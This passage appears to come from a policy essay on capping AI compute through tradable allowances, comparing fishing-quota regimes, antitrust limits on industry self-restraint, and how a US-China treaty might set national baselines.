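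Granting shares instead of fixed amounts lets the authority lower the cap without buying back allowances. This doesn't help entrants, because an incumbent with half the cap still has half after the cut. An authority that wants both a smaller cap and new competitors needs to shrink incumbents' shares as well. Since 2001, owners of fishing quota in New Zealand have received a separate entitlement each year for that year's catch, which they can sell while keeping their share. A compute authority could use the same separation to shrink the lasting shares on a timetable without reducing the current year's units.

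Buy-backs are still useful when the authority must act quickly and has promised not to withdraw units without payment. It should buy only units that holders have recently used, according to audited records, and announce beforehand what it will do if too few holders sell. Without that announcement, a holder that knows the authority needs its units will ask for more than they are worth.

Reductions and end dates should take effect automatically. New Zealand had a timetable for orange roughy, but someone in government had to carry out each step, and the industry only had to persuade the government to wait. If a grant states that the holder's share falls by a tenth each January, the holder needs new legislation to stop the reduction. The old Faroese licences had end dates, but a routine extension was enough to override them. The law could require a separate public vote on any extension, with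 an estimate of its value to each holder published beforehand. A determined majority could still reverse the policy, as the Faroese parliament did, but it would have to do so openly.

### The case for secure rights

Incumbents have good reasons to want more security than this. A data centre can operate for decades and often needs a long contract for electricity. A bank that sees the allowance shrinking will lend less or charge more. In New Zealand, fishing companies delayed major investments because they did not know how the Maori claims would end, according to an industry review that Mace and Sissenwine cite.

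Faroese salmon farming is a more hopeful example. The first licences, around 1980, lasted three years, and later ones lasted ten or twelve. Mrdalo reports that farmers put 8 per cent fewer fish into the sea in 2017–18 than in 1999–2000, but they first raised the fish on land to about 255 grams instead of 51, and the harvest was 89 per cent larger. Raising larger fish takes costly tanks, which a farmer with a three-year licence might not build. However, Mrdalo also credits stricter environmental rules and better technology, and the industry shrank to three large companies after two disease crises, so the effect of longer licences is hard to isolate.

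For AI, a more important benefit of security is that a developer sure of its share next year can halt a worrying training run without fear of losing its place. If officials can withdraw allowances at will, the developer may continue the run. It may also hesitate to criticise the government, since EchoStar's experience shows how much pressure a regulator can apply by threatening a licence.

These are arguments for known terms, which a grant can have without being permanent. If a five-year grant shrinks on a published timetable, a bank can see exactly what the firm will hold. The building outlasts the grant, but its owner can rent it to another holder. The authority should also rule out cuts outside the timetable except for proven non-use or a failed review, and safety pauses should not count as non-use. Investors may still demand a higher return than they would for a permanent right. An authority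 that wants AI investment to slow down can accept this more easily than one that is trying to attract data centres.

### National security and a handful of holders

AI compute is about as concentrated as pelagic fishing in the Faroe Islands. A few American technology companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and most of the leading developers own or rent computing power on a similar scale. These companies are few enough to organise without a trade association. They can also argue, as fishing companies can't, that taking their compute would help China overtake the United States.

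The national security argument is strongest when the cap binds only American firms. If 50 units pass from A to D and both are American, the country's total is unchanged, though D may use them less well. If the authority cancels the 50 units while China has no cap, the American total falls. The argument is weakest for idle units. A will probably describe them as a reserve for emergencies. The government can test this by letting the defence ministry hold emergency units itself and pay for them from its own budget. If the ministry won't pay, the units probably matter less to national security than A claims.

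### When laboratories limit themselves

The largest holders might prefer to agree on limits among themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and development limits, possibly including caps on training compute. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support and perhaps waivers of competition law.

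The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, and a good motive is unlikely to change that. If a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, courts instead weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. A court could see a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight suggests that courts would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

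Suppose firms A, B and C agree to each use 20 per cent less compute and keep their relative shares the same. They may be sincere about safety, but the agreement also raises the price of AI services and fixes each firm's position, which is the cartel effect that Buchanan and Tullock described. If they also agree not to sell units to D, the agreement becomes very hard to defend.

According to Holland & Knight, existing laws such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of joint research, offer only partial protection, so companies would need government involvement and possibly a new exemption. The cleanest solution is for the government to set the cap and issue the allowances. A company that obeys a legal limit isn't making an agreement with its rivals, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. An exemption for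 private agreements should cover safety limits for a fixed period and exclude any agreement on prices, customers or the sale of allowances. Otherwise the companies could decide among themselves how much compute a new entrant may use.

### Baselines between the United States and China

No court can order a great power to give up allowances, so withdrawal under a treaty depends on bargaining, much of it over the baseline. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in its data set in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the true ratio may differ. If the two countries split 1,000 units in the ratio 75 to 15, the United States would get 833 and China 167, whereas a split by population would give the United States about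 195 and China 805.

China can argue that basing allowances on existing chips would make the effects of American export controls permanent by treaty. The United States can reply that it paid for its data centres and that population has little to do with a country's need for AI chips. Cutting both holdings by 10 per cent would take 83 units from the United States and 17 from China, but would not settle the dispute. Moving from existing holdings to population shares in equal steps over ten years would take about 64 units from the United States every year, and two-thirds of the Senate seems unlikely to approve that.

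Plan A would cap each country's robots as well as its compute, which may make it easier to agree on withdrawing allowances from incumbents. China has more industrial robots, so it would want existing holdings to be the baseline for robots but not for compute, and the United States would want the reverse. Each could therefore concede something on the resource where it leads. But including robots would complicate the negotiations, because the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a robot.

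A ratio that one side regards as humiliating may not last. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited British, American and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, roughly in line with their existing fleets. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower figure, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. A compute treaty could set national shares for a short first period, perhaps three years, and fix in advance what happens if the parties can't agree on new ones. If the old shares continued, the United States would have little reason to negotiate, and if all shares ended, both countries would be free to race. A default that lowered both caps by the same percentage each year would give each country a reason to return to the talks, provided neither expected to gain more by leaving the treaty.
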